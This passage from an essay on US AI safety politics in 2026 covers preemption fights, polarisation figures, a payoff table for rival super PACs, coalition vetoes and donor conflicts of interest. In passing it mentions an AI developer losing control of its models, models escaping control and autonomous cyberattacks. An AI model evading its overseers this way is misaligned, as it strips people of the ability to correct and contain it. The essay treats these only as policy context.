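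The advocates' preference for waiting looks better than it did in June, since later texts had more safety provisions and less preemption. But none of these bills is law, and any that have not passed will lapse when the new Congress meets in January. A bill will then usually need 60 votes in the Senate and the signature of a president who has demanded one federal standard, so preemption could easily return as a condition of passage.

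### Whether lawmakers kept quiet

Leicht made the most serious claim about politicians' silence on AI. He wrote in the summer that AI money was turning every race it touched into a race about AI, and that party leaders in Congress were therefore urging members not to take any position on AI. He said politicians feared that their own races would become another fight like the one in Manhattan, whichever side started it. The claim is plausible, but he named no leader, member or document, and did not say how he knew.

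Others blamed only the industry. Common Dreams' "F*ck the Consultants" (September 2026) included the complaint that candidates were avoiding a popular issue "for fear of unleashing attack ads" from super PACs funded by AI billionaires. This is an opponent's interpretation of the candidates' motives, which the candidates might describe differently.

The silence may have more ordinary causes. Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA* (2026) agreed in August that the party had not set out a vision for AI, but noted that most voters did not rank the subject highly, apart from the link between data centres and electricity prices. Candidates who talked about rent instead of AI may simply have been responding to the polls. Parties also rarely write new platforms for midterm elections.

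Axios reported in *Democrats run on AI policy in 2026 campaigns* (2026) that a growing number of Democrats were making AI regulation central to their campaigns as early as February. Later in the year, candidates in dozens of races attacked the technology industry or its donors. But talking about data centres and AI billionaires is safer than backing a particular safety bill, so members who spoke out on those subjects could still have been timid about the bills.

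The House calendar is also ambiguous. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer and none had reached the floor by mid-September. Leaders may have wanted to spare their members a risky vote, or the August recess and the short session before the election may have left too little time.

Despite the ads against her, Trahan introduced a bill within two months and a stronger version after the election. But Leicht feared that other people would never come forward, and Trahan's persistence can't rule that out. All three December bills leave stronger state laws in place, which could mean that their sponsors prefer this, that the election made preemption unnecessary, or that no Democrat wanted to be the next to appear in an ARI advertisement. Interviews with members who considered co-sponsoring the June draft and decided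 against it would help distinguish these explanations, especially if the members agreed to be named.

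## Risks created by the advocates' responses

AI safety advocates can respond to accusations, subpoenas and hostile advertising in at least six ways:

- rebut the charges in public
- go to court, as Anthropic did over the Pentagon's designation
- spend money on elections
- build alliances with groups that have other concerns about AI
- recruit ordinary citizens to broaden the movement
- keep quiet and work with officials in private

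Election spending and alliances can do more lasting harm than a failed rebuttal or lawsuit usually does, because they affect which politicians will associate with AI safety and which bargains its supporters can accept. Many of the people worried about this want stronger AI safeguards themselves. They fear that the spending will make AI safety a partisan cause, provoke equal spending by opponents, tie advocates to allies who forbid compromise, and leave them dependent on the staff of AI companies.

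### Whether money makes AI safety partisan

Polarisation is the sorting of positions on an issue by political party. The argument that campaign money causes it has three steps:

1. Election spending raises the salience of AI, so more voters care about it.
2. When voters care about an issue, the parties tend to take opposite sides.
3. A bill that only one party supports cannot win the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate.

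Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026) reports that Public First Action hoped to make AI policy a standard campaign topic. The group's ads may have helped, but data centres, fears about jobs and OpenAI's loss of control over its models in July also drew attention to AI. It is impossible to tell from the 2026 results how much each contributed.

There is some evidence that attention divides people by party. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) review earlier surveys and note that support for AI often splits between left and right, especially when regulation or jobs are prominent. But Lundgren and Tallberg found no left-right split over whether AI requires regulation in general. Both findings could be true, since people who agree on a general statement may still disagree about a specific bill.

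Congress has already divided over AI. In 2024 House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to an AI task force, and they agreed on 85 recommendations. Two years later, NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. Newsweek scored members from one (most sceptical of AI) to five (most favourable).

| Measure | Republicans | Democrats |
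|---|---|---|
| Newsweek's average score on data centres | 3.64 | 1.97 |
| Newsweek's average score on national security | 4.4 | 3.9 |
| Share NOTUS judged generally positive about AI | Nearly 70 percent | Less than 15 percent |
| Share NOTUS judged generally critical of AI | Less than 15 percent | Nearly 60 percent |

The parties are 1.67 points apart on data centres but only half a point apart on national security, where both want to compete with China. Newsweek itself thought AI did not divide Congress neatly by party, according to *Newsweek Maps Congress on AI as Putin Aide Warns on Trade* (2026). The NOTUS categories were subjective and broad. A member could be rated "positive" for seeking faster permits for AI infrastructure or "critical" for worrying about privacy. About a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after their offices had a chance to object.

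None of these figures measures members' views on frontier safety, meaning how to keep the most advanced models from causing a disaster or escaping control. The parties seem closer on that subject. *What Washington Says About AGI* used two AI models to find and score members' statements on artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most intellectual work). Few members had taken the idea seriously in public, and those who had did not differ from the rest in ideology, though the paper warns that the scores are noisy. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reported that by September, lawmakers of both parties were proposing ways to address the danger of losing control of frontier models. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, wants developers to submit frontier models to the Energy Department before release,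 which is stricter than most Democratic proposals.

Some Republicans also see safety as an issue they could win. Two days after the election, *Republicans lost the AI argument in 2026* (Spicer, 2026) urged the party to write President Trump's AI accord into law before 2028. But sponsorship of frontier bills has become less evenly split between the parties. The June draft by Trahan and Obernolte had three sponsors from each party. By December, Obernolte had not joined Trahan's stricter version, and the SAFE AI Act draft had one Republican backer.

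Voters are much less divided than Congress. NOTUS reports that most Republicans and most Democrats oppose data centres near their homes, although their representatives are far apart on the subject. In a July survey, both parties' voters strongly supported a federal AI agency and government-designed tests (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*). Eth finds similar agreement in nearly every poll on AI policy. In October, 64 percent of Americans thought AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). None of these polls shows whether voters are polarising, because that would require asking both parties' supporters the same question every year and seeing whether the gap grew.

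The argument about Senate votes is mostly right. Democrats gained at least seven seats in November, which would give them about 54, so a safety bill would still need several Republican votes and Trump's signature. A party can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, as Democrats did with their climate law in 2022, but the Byrd rule would keep most safety requirements, such as a licence for new models, out of a budget bill. Laws passed by one party are also easier to undo. Republicans cut much of the climate law's support for clean energy in 2025.

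AI might well become partisan whatever the advocates do. The United States has only two large parties, primaries reward candidates who fight the other side, and a technology that could change millions of jobs is unlikely to stay obscure. Rep. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, pointed to a cause unrelated to campaign money when he told NOTUS that Trump's hands-off approach at the start of his term had "really set things back in Congress".

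Even if polarisation is inevitable, its timing matters. Suppose Congress has a one in five chance each year of passing a bipartisan safety law until the issue becomes partisan in 2029. If spending made it partisan in 2028 instead, the advocates would lose one of those chances. This is an argument for working quietly while the parties still agree, an approach sometimes called "Secret Congress". Many advocates preferred this approach for years, but Transformer argues that it made people on all sides distrust them.

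The other safeguard is to fund both parties, as Public First does. In November, though, the four Republican House candidates it backed lost, while the Democrats it backed in Colorado, Ohio, Pennsylvania and California won, according to Gage. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska was the only Republican it backed who won. The national swing to the Democrats probably explains most of these results, but the network still gained fewer new Republican allies than it funded.

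Other safety-linked committees do not try to be bipartisan. Gage describes Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, a committee whose leaders include a veteran of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign, as hoping to "make Democrats the party that stands up to" the industry. All the candidates they targeted in the general election lost, and all but one were Republicans. Rouhandeh found that by late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats. A Republican senator who sees that record may not distinguish Public First from the others.

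Much of the partisan conflict over AI is about data centres. Advocates could lower the risk of polarisation by keeping frontier safety separate from that dispute, but they would then have to campaign without the AI issue that voters care about most.

### How spending attracts spending

Leicht argues that concentrated political spending provokes opposition. When one network endorses a candidate, its rival has reason to defeat that candidate, both to keep an opponent out of Congress and to deny the first network a public victory. If a donor then increases the effort, he writes, "the natural correcting forces will oppose you all the more".

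A simple game shows why two networks might keep spending even when both regret it. Suppose a race offers 10 points of influence over AI policy. If neither network spends, each gets 5 points. Running a campaign lowers a network's final score by 3 points. A network that spends alone takes 9 of the 10 points, but if both spend, their campaigns cancel out and each still takes 5. The table lists Public First's final score first.

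| | Leading the Future stays out | Leading the Future spends |
|---|---|---|
| Public First stays out | 5 and 5 | 1 and 6 |
| Public First spends | 6 and 1 | 2 and 2 |

Each network scores higher by spending, whatever the other does. Spending raises its score from 5 to 6 if its rival doesn't spend, and from 1 to 2 if its rival does. So both spend and score 2, though each would score 5 if both stopped. If only Public First stopped, its score would fall to 1 and Leading the Future's would rise to 6.

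The trap exists only if unopposed money works. Leicht also thinks opponents can counteract a conspicuous campaign "with a fraction of the funds" by drawing attention to it. Suppose this bad publicity moved 3 points from a lone spender to its rival, leaving the spender with 3 and the rival with 4. Each network would then do better by staying out, with 5 points instead of 3 if its rival stayed out and 4 instead of 2 if its rival spent. South Carolina's Senate race partly resembled this version, because Annie Andrews used her opponent's AI money against her. If voters dislike such money enough, the best response may be to publicize it and spend nothing.

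Leicht reports a good reply from campaign operatives. If safety donors had left Alex Bores undefended, Leading the Future might have gained a reputation like Fairshake's for ending the careers of politicians its donors disliked. The game above covers only one race. If an easy victory over Bores had also lost the advocates 1 point in each of ten later races, staying out of Manhattan would have left them 10 points worse off than the table shows. The reply is strongest for the first big fight, when other politicians are still deciding whether to believe the threat. But Leading the Future also had a reputation to protect, which gave it another reason to keep spending.

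Rivals can stop escalating their spending if they can hold each other to an agreement. In the 2012 Massachusetts Senate race, Scott Brown and Elizabeth Warren agreed that if an outside group advertised to help one of them, that candidate would donate half the ad's cost to a charity the other chose. Outside groups ran few television or radio ads. AI donors would find such a deal harder to enforce, since anyone left out of it could start a new committee.

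In 2026, concentrated money provoked a stronger reaction from the safety side than from the industry. Public First Action's organizers told Axios that their surge of donations in June reflected a backlash against industry super PACs. The industry did not respond with a similar surge. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, and a spokesman for the investor Ron Conway said Conway regretted giving to it, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). By Gage's post-election count, safety-side super PACs had spent $44.4 million and industry-side super PACs $27.9 million. These totals should have been much closer if spending by one side prompted equal spending by the other.

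The networks also fought each other less often than Leicht suggests. By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future and 10 of the 11 backed by Public First had won their primaries, according to an article republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Both networks could hardly have done so well if they had usually backed opposing candidates. They did so in one Florida House race, where Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat supported by Leading the Future, beat Scott Singer, the Republican supported by Public First.

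An equally strong reaction may still come. Leading the Future has money left to spend and says that 2028 "will show who actually cares". Hashim and Irwin expect it to return with a much more partisan plan.

Advocates have also begun to use deterrence. In October, Guardrails Action told candidates they would face "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety rules (Gold, 2026, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*). Stating a demand openly is more honest than attacking a politician over an unrelated issue. But this approach still relies on fear of defeat, and advocates who use it will find it harder to object when the industry does the same.

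### What allies may forbid

Leicht describes the alliance against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws as ranging from committed Democrats to the Breitbart right. He argues that such a broad alliance is good at blocking bills but poor at bargaining. Many of its members, including labour unions and child safety groups, would never give up state laws in return for rules on frontier AI alone. Advocates who depend on them would therefore have to refuse that deal too, even if it greatly reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

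In a hypothetical example, an advocacy group has a 30 percent chance of stopping a bad bill alone and a 90 percent chance with five allies. Each ally can veto a particular compromise, and each has an independent 80 percent chance of accepting it. The chance that all five accept is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. The alliance triples the group's chance of stopping a bad bill but makes a good compromise much harder to accept. A broad alliance is therefore most useful when the main danger is a harmful law, and its members' vetoes do the most damage when a useful deal is within reach.

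It is unclear whether the allies have a veto. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed Trahan's June draft and ran ads against her, but it may have done so because it thought the deal itself was bad. Its president, Brad Carson, has said he could accept preemption under a strong federal law. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place, so they do not force the alliance to choose between federal rules and state laws, but a Senate compromise in 2027 might. If that compromise included strong frontier safety rules and Carson still refused it for the sake of his allies, that would be the first clear example supporting Leicht's argument.

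Defenders of the alliance believe they would have no power without the commitments. By Leicht's own account, they expect Democrats to lead on technology regulation and think no Democrat can build a majority while opposing labour, child safety groups and public opinion. The allies also have reasons to object. A union that helped stop the moratorium has no obligation to accept weaker protection for its members just because the bill protects everyone from a different danger.

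Leicht would rather have many safety organizations with different politics than one dominant network. A Republican presidential candidate might listen to a donor who cares about AI safety but not to one with roots in the Democratic establishment. A left-wing populist might avoid a group that takes money from AI companies. Separate groups could make the case to each of them, and could support the same safety rules even if they disagreed about jobs or copyright. If one strategy failed, the others could continue. Leicht admits that building organizations to match donors' opinions may seem undemocratic and elitist.

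A single large organization can strike compromises more easily because it can make a promise and keep it. Suppose a senator agrees to a deal with the only important safety group in exchange for a promise not to run hostile ads. If there are ten groups, the other nine can still run them, so the promise protects the senator much less. Leicht accepts that his plan would bring more conflict among advocates and thinks some of it would be healthy. His plan would also give the senator more potential defenders. Whether lawmakers became bolder would depend on how often the new groups defended people who compromised and how often they attacked them.

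### Money from AI company staff

Employees of the leading AI companies may soon be able to give far more than they do now. Leicht expects many of them to become very rich when their employers go public, and some to put the money into politics. If 500 employees each held $20 million in shares and gave away 5 percent, they would supply $500 million, more than three times the $140 million that Leading the Future announced in April.

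Advocates' reliance on this money supports the charge of regulatory capture. Campaign Legal Center counts Anthropic, OpenAI and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz as "Big AI", a small group of donors with a clear interest in how governments regulate the technology. Citation Needed describes the Public First network as funded mainly by Anthropic. *Democrats Are Playing With the AI Fire* (Gallagher, 2026) warns Democrats against letting companies that want favourable rules pay for politics and safety work.

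Anthropic itself has given a large share of Public First Action's money, though it may not be a majority. In June, when the company had given $20 million, the group said it had raised more than $80 million. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, which brought its share to at most 40 percent. That estimate relies on the group's own total. The group does not name its donors, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the rest came from Anthropic's staff or investors.

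An employee's financial interest can conflict with a sincere belief. Someone with $20 million in shares loses $2 million if a strict law cuts the company's value by a tenth, but gains if the law hurts competitors more. Staff can still disagree with their employers, as the revolt at OpenAI over Greg Brockman's gifts showed. Leicht says potential donors disagree widely, and that some favour nationalizing the leading labs.

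Advocates who depend on a donor may also be reluctant to criticize it. Many advocates attacked the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in the autumn, so the movement as a whole has not been silenced. A better test would be whether the groups whose budgets depend on Anthropic are willing to criticize it. A director who could lose 40 percent of the group's income would know that criticism might lead to layoffs, even if nobody at Anthropic ever made a threat.

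Several safeguards would help:

- **Disclosure.** A group could name its large donors and their employers, so that voters and lawmakers could allow for the donors' interests.
- **A cap on one company's share.** If Public First Action had about $60 million from other sources, a limit of 25 percent would have let it accept $20 million from Anthropic and not $40 million. A stricter version would also count gifts from Anthropic's staff.
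- **Gifts paid years in advance.** A donor who has already paid cannot punish the group for criticism next month.
- **Independent decisions.** A board without AI company staff could choose candidates and policy positions, and publish its reasons when they matched a donor's commercial interests.
- **Selling shares first.** A donor who no longer owns part of the company gains less from laws that favour it.

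Leicht's proposal for many organizations would not solve this problem by itself. Ten groups with different strategies would still share the same source of money if they all relied on employees of Anthropic and OpenAI. They would also need donors from outside the industry.

### Donation records and careers

Campaign filings name all but the smallest donors, so a future employer can look up whom a person has supported. Federal law bars agencies from hiring career civil servants by party, but a president may choose political appointees on that basis. An AI researcher who has given only to one party might therefore lose a chance to advise an administration of the other.

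The risk from donating matters mainly to people who want government jobs. Suppose a researcher thinks that a senior government post would let her do as much good as giving away $200,000, and she has a 10 percent chance of getting it. If a $3,500 donation reduced that chance to 8 percent, the expected loss would be $4,000 worth of good, which is more than the donation. For a software engineer with no plans to enter government, the expected loss is probably close to zero, because few people will ever look up the donation record. Giving to both parties may reduce suspicion, but a hostile official can still cite whichever donation he dislikes.

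Donations can also make lawmakers less likely to trust expert advice. Leicht told Transformer that the safety community's strongest assets were its experts' credibility and the public's general support for regulation. A senator who disagrees with testimony on model testing can more easily dismiss it if the witness has spent the year raising money for the senator's opponents. The fundraising would not make the testimony wrong, but most senators cannot check the technical claims themselves. Organizations can limit the damage by keeping researchers who testify separate from staff who work on campaigns.

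### Speaking about other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* argues that AI safety advocates should take every political position their goal requires, such as supporting controls on computing power, and no others. It gives the example of an imaginary astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, but who posts constantly about zoning reform between television interviews. People start to doubt that she really believes in the asteroid, and those who dislike her views on zoning stop listening. The essay proposes that organizations stay formally nonpartisan, that people in public roles keep unrelated opinions to themselves, and that the movement seek allies in both parties.

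The essay cites climate change as a warning. Protecting the planet for future generations could have had broad support, but the fossil fuel industry spent decades portraying it as a left-wing cause. The essay argues that activists contributed to this by taking positions on many other subjects, which made climate policy look like part of a wider political agenda. This claim is hard to test. Climate policy threatened powerful industries and relied on regulation that many conservatives already opposed, so it might have divided the parties even if activists had spoken only about climate. One reader replied that the split is less complete than it looks, citing a survey in which almost half the potential supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, favoured climate action.

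Another reader thought that avoiding the left had already done harm. The reader argued that if people worried about AI had belonged to the left, they would have been more suspicious of commercial motives and fewer would have joined the companies building it. The essay's author answered that most staff at these companies were apolitical and that many on the left did not think AI would be transformative. Advocates who stay silent on other political issues also give up part of their public life for a benefit nobody has measured. An experiment could measure it by showing voters the same warning about AI from a scientist who also posts about immigration and from one who does not.

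### Which candidates the money backs

Public First has faced a different credibility problem over its choice of allies. In early 2026, advocacy groups complained to the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, that the leaders of a new party commission on AI had deep ties to large technology companies, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Public First helped one co-chair of the commission, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina, survive her primary and ran an ad praising another, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey.

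A critic can fairly ask why Public First, which campaigns against the industry's influence, is helping politicians whom other critics of the industry distrust. Foushee's margin was so small that the money may have decided the race. Public First could answer that commission leaders help to shape their party's policy, and that a lawmaker with friends in the industry may still vote for safety rules. The leaders' votes on the December bills, if Congress takes them up, would be better evidence of where they stand than their industry contacts. Leading the Future, on the other side, made a similar choice when it spent $200,000 supporting Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act.

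### Recruiting ordinary citizens

Some advocates think the movement needs fewer large donors and many more members. Alex McCoy of Humans First, a political advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will eventually pass laws on AI and that the organized groups that show up will shape them. John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that tries to explain extinction risk to the public, wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to speak in their own communities. Akshyae Singh co-founded an eight-week fellowship that trains online video creators to talk about AI safety.

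A broader membership would help with several of the other risks. Thousands of small donors would reduce dependence on AI company staff, and members from both parties would make it harder to portray AI safety as the project of a few rich people in San Francisco. Broader recruitment might also bring in people the movement has neglected, such as women. They are more than twice as concerned about AI as men, according to Seismic's 2025 survey, but few of them work in the field.

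Leicht fears that a popular movement would become an "omnicause", a campaign about every complaint at once. People join because of jobs, data centres or their children's safety, and bills on those subjects may leave out catastrophic risk. The Seismic survey supports part of his concern, since extinction ranked last among the public's worries. But Transformer argues that a cause ranked so low may need to join a coalition to get onto the agenda at all.

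This plan conflicts with the advice to avoid taking up a second cause, because advocates would talk about jobs and data centres to attract people who would not join over the risk of extinction. Dividing the topics among groups might ease the conflict. Unions could speak about jobs and parents' groups about chatbots, while technical experts spoke only about dangerous models. All of them could support a bill such as SB 53, as labour and safety groups did in California. The arrangement would be hardest to maintain if a lawmaker offered the experts what they wanted during a negotiation and left the other groups out.
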